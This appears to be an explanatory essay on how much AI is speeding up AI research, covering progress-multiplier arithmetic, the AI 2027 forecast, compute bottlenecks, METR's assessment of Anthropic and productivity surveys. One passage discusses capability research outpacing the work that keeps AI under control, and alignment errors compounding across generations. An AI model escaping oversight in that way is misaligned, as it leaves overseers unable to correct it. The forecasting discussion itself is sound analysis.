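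Patel's example is the transformer. Several researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful before the 2017 paper introduced the design, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If even the field's biggest idea was mostly a good combination of existing ones, then the tendency to recombine ideas that Si and colleagues found in AI's proposals may be less of a handicap than it looks.

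Clark reaches a similar view because he thinks AI research is mostly routine scaling and fixing, which Anthropic also credits for most progress. He conceded in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he thought it could improve itself without them, only more slowly. He and Patel both think AI may be able to take over AI research within about two years.

The Riemann proof is also evidence about whether AI can produce new ideas, but it is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say how much of it is new. Tao said in March that mathematicians expected any proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version used many things people had toyed with but never put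 together. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different.

In an account that Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the two of them towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right situation to apply them in. He says Claude then got far ahead of him and supplied steps that astonished him. So a person with excellent taste still chose the direction, but the AI contributed much more than checking and calculation.

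### What is hard to check

The mathematical results came in a field where a computer can check a proof exactly, with far less work than it takes to find one. Checking an idea in AI research can take a great deal of compute. Small experiments need little, but Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the past decade's efficiency gains appeared only in large training runs. To confirm that an idea works at that scale, a company may have to devote a large share of its chips to it for weeks. An AI with a thousand promising ideas therefore has to choose a few to test, which takes research taste.

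Mathematicians also had a clear question to answer. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer, but nobody has written down a question whose answer is AGI. Researchers can name abilities that AI lacks, such as continuing to learn for years, but someone must turn each into a test before a program can score attempts at it. ARC-AGI-3 did this for learning an unfamiliar game, and AI met that test within months. Writing such tests may be the hardest work left for people.

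New concepts take even longer to judge. In a 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century to confirm that an idea was a conceptual breakthrough. Ord points out that someone could have explained the geometry of higher dimensions to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of it for two thousand years. AI researchers can judge ideas sooner, because they can see whether an idea improves a model's performance. Even so, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first very successful product built on it.

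AI companies can check some aspects of research taste, however. Models can practise predicting experiments' results, as Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested, and the companies can score the predictions against records of many thousands of past experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could also reward a model for work that AI reviewers approve of, if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. Their own test can't show whether reviewers can do this, because both papers in it were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

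Whether a more capable model will still do what people want is harder to score than any of this. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* warns that AI might automate the research that makes models more capable while the research that keeps them under control falls behind, because there is no set of correct answers for human values. Clark adds that small errors would build up if each generation of AI trained the next. If a method of keeping AI in line worked 99.9% as well in each generation as in the one before, it would be only about 61% as effective after 500 generations. A company that wanted to avoid this would have to keep people checking the work, even if AI could do everything else.

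## How human-only research time converts into calendar time

AI can bring AGI sooner even if it does only part of the research. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up software progress. If it stays constant, calendar time is human-only research time divided by the multiplier, so a century of human-only research takes 50 years if the multiplier is 2, about 33 years if it is 3, and 10 years if it is 10.

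The speedup from AI probably won't stay constant for decades, since the research improves the AI that is helping with it. If AI and people together start at twice the human-only pace and this multiplier doubles every year, it climbs from 2 to 4 in the first calendar year, and they complete about 2.9 human-only years of work. The next four years add 5.8, 11.5, 23 and 46, for a total of about 89.5. By then the multiplier is 64, and the remaining ten and a half of the 100 human-only years take about two months.

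The exact calculation adds up the multiplier over time. The multiplier after *t* years is 2 × 2^*t*, so the work done in *T* years is 2 × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting this equal to 100 gives 2^*T* = 35.7, so *T* is about 5.2 years.

| Human-only research | Multiplier stays at 2 | Starts at 2, doubles every two years | Starts at 2, doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
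| 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 years | 50 years | 8.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 400 years | 200 years | 12.3 years | 7.1 years |

With a constant multiplier, reaching AGI takes four times as long if it is four centuries of human work away, the top of Hanson's range, than if it is one century away. With a multiplier that doubles every year, it takes only two more calendar years. This smaller difference depends on a strong assumption about the end of the period. In the one-century case, the multiplier reaches 71, and more than half of the research happens in the last twelve months.

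### Reworking the AI 2027 numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a growing multiplier of this kind in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. To convert their 4, 19 and 95 years of human-only research into calendar time, they guessed a multiplier for each milestone: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the SAR, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for ASI. Between one milestone and the next, each equal amount of progress raises the multiplier by the same factor.

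A slice of research that would take humans one year takes 1/*m* calendar years when the multiplier is *m*. Adding up the slices of a stretch of *H* human-only years, while the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, gives:

calendar time = *H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

For the first stretch this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.40 years.

| Stretch | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time by the formula | Median in the published simulation |
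|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first row differs because the simulation allows for the possibility that the coder is already a SAR, which lowers the human-only median to about 3.4 years and the formula's answer to 0.34. The other rows agree because the simulation varied the human-only times but held the multipliers fixed. The published ranges are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation's upper end of 56 years for the middle stretch also looks odd, since the formula converts 380 years, the longest human-only time in the 80% range, into about 6.

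Altogether, 118 years of human-only research take about ten calendar months. AGI probably comes 4 to 12 human-only years after the superhuman coder, or five to seven calendar months at these multipliers.

### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder starts from Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that the coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. People would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways such fast coding could help with these other parts.

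The biggest gain came from using chips flexibly. A company that gave its best team all of its chips today, instead of a fifth of them, might speed that team up by only half, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding, the team might go five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this gain at 1.5 to 3 times. They estimated a further 1.2 to 2 times from running smaller experiments, the same range from wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs, and a little from more elaborate experiments. They multiplied these gains together, reduced the total because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and rounded the result from 5.8 down to 5.

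The same method gave 417 for a SAR, which they rejected as too high. That makes the 5 doubtful as well, and they acknowledged that it suggests a lower value. For the SAR they relied on surveys instead. They started from a guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their present speed, and with a thirtieth at about 22%. People who worked 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast. Thirty times as many copies might triple that, raising everyone to the level of the best researcher might multiply it by another 2.5, and the lack of diversity would roughly halve it, which gave a result of 26.

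Five current or former employees of leading AI companies answered a separate question, and their answers gave an estimate of 24 after adjustment. This agrees with the other estimate, but the two aren't fully independent because both use the same guess of 2.5 for researcher quality.

The later multipliers depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two of these median-to-best jumps above a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a further factor of 8 for ASI. The friends were comparing people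 they knew, and nobody has seen a researcher two jumps above the best human.

At that level the multiplier becomes hard to interpret, because the human-only time for some discoveries may be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI may eventually discover things that humans working alone never would, just as humans have discovered things that chimpanzees never could.

Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that fully automated AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If the SAR's multiplier were 8 instead of 25, and the two later multipliers shrank proportionally, to 80 and 640, the 118 years of human-only research would take a little over two years instead of ten months. That is still very fast, so the forecast of a quick takeoff depends much less on the exact figure of 25 than on the multiplier reaching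 the hundreds.

### Why labour uplift is larger than the multiplier

Labour uplift, the speedup of the researchers themselves, has to be larger than the progress multiplier because researchers aren't the only input to progress. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists who thought twice as fast at Los Alamos would not have halved the time it took to build the atomic bomb, because they would still have had to wait for the uranium.

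*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from overall progress to the labour uplift behind it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wrote it in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before.

AI research has little immediate effect on how many chips a company can buy, so any speedup has to come from better software. If software accounted for half of past progress, software progress must triple for total progress to double. If it accounted for two thirds, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

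Software progress in turn depends on labour and on the compute used to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two multiply together with equal weight, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. If experiment compute stays fixed, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

That is the uplift needed on the first day of the doubled pace. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, and each later improvement takes more work to find. Before AI helped much, growth in hiring and compute offset this. Hiring has not sped up to match the new pace, so the uplift must keep rising to hold progress at double speed. After several months at that speed, Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10, though she considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

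Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside and does everything faster, including reading and talking. Ten times as many researchers would get much less done, because they would have to coordinate and could not all work on the same step at once. An AI that does 90% of the work does not by itself provide a tenfold uplift either, since much of that work may be things nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

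How much higher labour productivity speeds up progress depends heavily on the weight given to labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and counts software as two thirds of progress. On those figures, a fourfold increase in labour productivity makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace takes about a 5.3-fold increase. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes a 3.7-fold increase at 0.7 and a 21-fold increase at 0.3.

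Greenblatt estimates that the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. Anthropic suggested in April that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then saw. Its survey had put that uplift at fourfold, which implies a requirement of 40. Greenblatt thought this far too high, and by his formula an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, gives a lower figure of 3.5, but that is the uplift Greenblatt's formula requires to double software progress alone.

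A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of Cotra's equal split between compute and headcount. To keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If both sacrifices would reduce a team's progress by the same amount, compute carries about 59% of the weight and headcount 41%, which is not far from Cotra's split.

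The same answers fit a tenfold uplift much less well. If labor and compute are weighted equally, a researcher who would give up at most 30% of compute to keep the agents is getting an uplift of about 1.4 from them. The figure may be low because the researchers imagined falling back on slightly older agents rather than none. OpenAI is also a different company, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Even so, the gap is wide enough that 10 looks like the high end.

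If compute keeps growing during the century of human-led research, AI speeds up only the software part of progress. With software at two thirds of progress, a software multiplier of 10 makes overall progress 7 times as fast, and the century takes 14 years instead of 10. With a multiplier of 2, it takes 60 years instead of 50.

### The compute bottleneck

Under the square-root rule, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute, although the amount needed is large. Sceptics doubt this because they think that labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other and that extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without more compute.

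Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is a simple way to quantify the objection. If a share *s* of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes *L* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*L*) times as fast. The speedup never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *L* is. If waiting for experiments takes a fifth of the time, research can go at most five times as fast, so a century of human-only research takes at least 20 years.

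| Labour uplift | Speedup by the square-root rule | Speedup if a fifth of the work cannot be hurried |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.0 |

Up to an uplift of 16, the speedup with a ceiling is slightly larger than under the square-root rule. Above 16, the two rules diverge quickly. So the speedups companies have seen so far can't show which rule is right, and forecasts that depend on multipliers in the hundreds rely on an untested part of the table. A low ceiling does look unlikely, because if AI has already made software progress two to three times as fast, at most a third to a half of the work can be impossible to speed up.

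If AI could speed up research at most fivefold, the 118 human-only years in the *AI 2027* forecast would take almost 24 years instead of ten months. The limit would delay AGI much less, because the 4 to 12 human-only years between a superhuman coder and AGI would still take only about one to two and a half years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't shorten it. Under the law, research can at most double in speed. But if AI picks experiments that are each three times as informative, progress is three times as fast even though no experiment finishes sooner. The forecast therefore depends on research taste, the part of research at which AI is weakest.

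A lab with abundant labour can also redesign an experiment so that a smaller version answers the same question, or move effort to research that needs few chips. It can check the code for bugs before a run starts, watch the run overnight and stop it once the answer is clear. Some of this is already happening. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them.

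These savings are hard to count on for ideas that work only at large scale. Running AI researchers also uses chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, 62% more than in September.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so adding a lot more thinking would not speed things up enormously.

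Informal polls collected by Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest the same thing. Six AI safety researchers estimated that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast, while a tenth as much would cut them to 60% of their speed. This asymmetry is what one would expect if labor and compute can't easily replace each other. The respondents used less compute than researchers at the leading companies do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for their forecast. Six people is a very small sample, though, and the adjustment was a guess.

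Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay responding to *AI 2027*, raises a larger objection. It argues that research could speed up by as much as 100 times only if coding and the efficient use of chips were all that held it back. Much of research instead involves exploring data, building intuitions and committing to a training run on a hunch. While training the Tülu 3 models, the author's team found that a small dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved mathematics. This was luck, and no score would have led an automated search to it. The essay expected no obvious acceleration for several years. METR's estimate of a doubling contradicts that, but it is still far below a multiplier of 100.

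### What the spending of AI companies shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from labour to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

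The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means they were good substitutes.

Counting experiments instead of raw compute reversed the result. A useful experiment often has to be nearly as large as the leading models, which have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even as computation got cheaper. The elasticity on this version was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

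The data aren't good enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, but the second version depends on measuring that number. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their staff counts also include people outside research. The first version has better data, but it leaves out the growing size of experiments, which is the main point of the objection.

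Training compute has grown about 125-fold in three years, which counts against a hard ceiling. If companies could have used extra researchers three years ago, and researchers and compute are strict complements, companies should now have far more compute than their researchers can use and be desperate for labour. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that experiments had to grow as fast as compute did. That is partly true, but some experiments stay small, so it probably isn't true enough to support a ceiling near two.

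Kwa points to evidence that the tasks AI doesn't speed up do not strictly limit a researcher's output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If half of their time had gone on thinking, writing and talking, which AI did not speed up, and code was useful only in fixed proportion to that work, then even instant coding would have let them at most double both. Kwa allows that some of the new code may be wordy or barely useful, and other people at METR disagree with his conclusions. His argument also concerns researchers' time, not chips, so it weakens the general case for hard ceilings but not the specific case for a compute ceiling.

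Compute for experiments can also grow, which would raise any limit it places on research speed. Kwa assumes it is tripling every year, and with an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone raises total research input about 1.6-fold annually. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour uplift reached 3.5, software research would go about five times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to argue that AI deserves less credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, when labour and compute rise by the same factor, software progress rises by that factor too. A software speedup of 2.5 would then need a labour uplift of only 2.5, instead of 5.3, and without the additional chips AI would have produced a speedup of about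 1.7. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR had put it at 80%.

According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the supply of compute also grew, so here too it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

METR, which had far better access to Anthropic's data than any outsider, looked directly for bottlenecks. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would significantly slow progress over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

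## How much AI has sped up research at AI companies so far

The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, training compute figures, headcounts, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and counts of code written. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speedup collected data for them and commented on the analysis. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests as too sensitive.

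METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The past year's gains were therefore about as large as those of the previous two years combined, according to METR in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

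METR's overall uncertainty is wider than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the speedup appears only in models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that comes with a model) for Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped only once, when the Mythos model arrived, with no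 lasting change in pace, though Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speedup

Training compute was already growing several-fold a year during the baseline period, so the old rate of progress includes the effect of that growth. More compute could therefore explain the acceleration only if compute had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for each area of work and was confident that this had not happened.

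METR's researchers thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German repost of METR's summary. They reasoned that progress depends on compute and that ideas get harder to find, so without faster compute growth, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

Outsiders can check the claim about compute only roughly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, cites Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train it. That is close to Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading models. But the analysis found no reliable figures for Anthropic's models alone, so they could still be above the trend.

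METR guessed that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. If the overall speedup is 1.9 times, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7.

Causes other than AI's help with research probably mattered more at the start. METR thinks they played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, and traced it to reasoning models. Companies introduced these in 2024,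 when AI was doing little of the research.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in the first version of Mythos, who confirmed that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. So one of the steepest stretches of the curve may have had little to do with AI. This doesn't contradict METR's 80%, which describes October 2026, but it means that a company can speed up sharply for reasons other than AI, so a steeper curve alone is weak evidence of AI's help.

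METR's finding about training compute is also consistent with Tadepalli's objection that much of the speedup came from chips for experiments, because a company can run far more experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster.

### What could be wrong with the estimate

The public cannot check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the removed material. METR says that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way, that its own team disagreed in places, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

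Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the cuts the same day. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

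Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and wants Congress to demand the full report. According to The Indian Express, other critics objected less to the measurement than to Anthropic speeding up progress while warning that fast progress is dangerous. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge the 80% figure because it depends most on evidence they can't see.

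METR's independence makes its result more credible. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. The result also went against what its team expected.

The index adds further doubt because it covers the checkable tasks at which AI improves fastest, so a high score can overstate how useful a model is. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic checks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's version of the index may also lean more towards coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's does. METR warns that the index may also understate AI's usefulness, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect on the real world.

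The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than METR measured, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The choice of when the acceleration began can matter even more when there are only a few models to go on. In the analysis of the first Mythos model, the speedup was 1.86 if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. METR had several newer models to work with, so its estimate should depend less on any single one.

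Finally, the doubling comes from people who work with AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. One of METR's conclusions, as McCandlish summarizes it, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. We therefore can't infer much from the measured speedup about how fast research would go if AI also chose the experiments.

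### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR measured. *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, cites an early system card in which the heaviest users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. By March 2026, the median in the company's poll of 130 staff was 4. Later in the year, staff using Mythos 5 estimated the uplift at about 6, and in October those using the best internal model estimated it at about 12.

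METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them quickly on Slack, and speeding up each person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The square-root rule suggests that an uplift of 12 for every researcher would make software progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

METR had been just as critical of an earlier survey. In May 2026, it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section's survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR 2026, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR also criticized the questions as coarse and poorly framed, and thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup well before AI could do all of the research.

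METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that matters too little to the project for anyone to have taken a week to build it by hand.

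The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the same proportions held for them, working 12 times as fast would mean producing roughly 6 to 8 times as much value.

Even these lower answers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people judge this. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

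Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The upward trend is more believable than the size of the figures, because people who exaggerate by the same amount each year can still be right that the gains are growing. But respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so anyone who believed that AI was improving fast would naturally have given rising figures.

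### The trial in which AI slowed people down

The strongest reason to distrust such answers is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the method. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each supplied real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

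The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before they started, they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 programmers, said using AI was like having a button with a 1% chance of solving everything, and that it was more pleasant to keep pressing it than to do the hard work of solving the problem himself. Nate Rush, who worked on the study, said METR did not yet know why the programmers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed so badly. He added that METR had measured only time, which is one part of productivity.

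The slowdown result is now out of date. The AI tools in the trial were about a year and a half old by the time METR assessed Anthropic, and the programmers knew their own code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Their misjudgement of AI's effect is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks AI has cut a task's time by a fifth, when it has added a fifth, is wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would still leave a reported uplift of 12 at about 8, so the trial does not show that Anthropic's staff imagined their gains. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as the gains grow.

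METR started a second trial to find out how things had changed, but it could not get a reliable answer. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that many programmers relied on AI so heavily that they refused to do tasks without it. The trial needed some work done without AI for comparison, and the people who gain most from the tools are presumably the least willing to give them up, so losing them would make AI look less useful than it is. Posts that reported an 18% productivity boost from the new trial misread it, in Bowley's view, because METR had said the data were too compromised for a firm result. In February 2026 METR announced that it would redesign the experiment.

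The failure is still some evidence of how much programmers value AI. In early 2025 they were willing to let a coin toss decide whether they could use it, and a year later many were not. They may be wrong about how much it helps them, but refusing has more consequences for them than a survey answer does.

### Eight times as much code

Merged code is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up research, so the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic is attractive as evidence. Kwa calculated what it implies, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the two. If code output rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

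That result hardly changes if the two kinds of work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers with fast coding tools will shift their time to the other work. Coding then takes up only 17% of their time, so eight times as much code means that coding has become about 23 times as fast, and their output rises to 2.75 times the old level. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers will spend 83% of their time on code, coding need only have become about five times as fast, and output rises to 2.9 times the old level. Harder substitution thus implies a larger coding speedup but makes any given speedup raise output less. These effects almost cancel at an eightfold increase in code, though they would not at a much larger or smaller one.

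Counting lines of code may overstate the increase in output, because programmers using AI may write more lines for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's programmers now write 1.8 times as many lines per task, near the middle of that range, their real output has risen about 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.

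But wordiness can't explain most of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the later models were not much wordier.

Another problem is code that nobody needs. Kwa says that people at METR now make things they would never have built by hand, such as diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another. A commenter on Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* described something similar in product development, where a team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research is like that, the amount of code could keep rising with little effect on progress.

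Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that its overall pace was well short of doubling and that the gains were mostly in engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum essay, more cautiously put the speedup at 1.6 in engineering and only 1.15 to 1.2 in overall progress, because progress depends on much besides engineering. METR's figure for October is far above that estimate. The speedup probably did grow during the year, but some of the gap must reflect how little anyone outside the companies could see.

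### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI makes research faster, discoveries should arrive faster too. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They used public records up to August 2026 to plot discoveries over time in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the lines got steeper around January 2026.

| Field | What they counted | Earlier | Later |
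|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by August 5, 2026 |
| Security | Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025 | 342 by August 4, 2026 |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | 377 in January 2026 | 743 in July 2026 |
| Algorithms | Yearly speed gain of Gurobi, a program that solves planning problems | 13.1% in 2024 | 0.6% in 2025 |

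Security flaws were found much faster, and mathematics sped up somewhat. Paper counts are a poor measure of progress in mathematics, but by August AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The pace of progress in algorithms showed no clear change in any of seven long-running series. Stockfish, a chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its records list just one small speed improvement from a language model.

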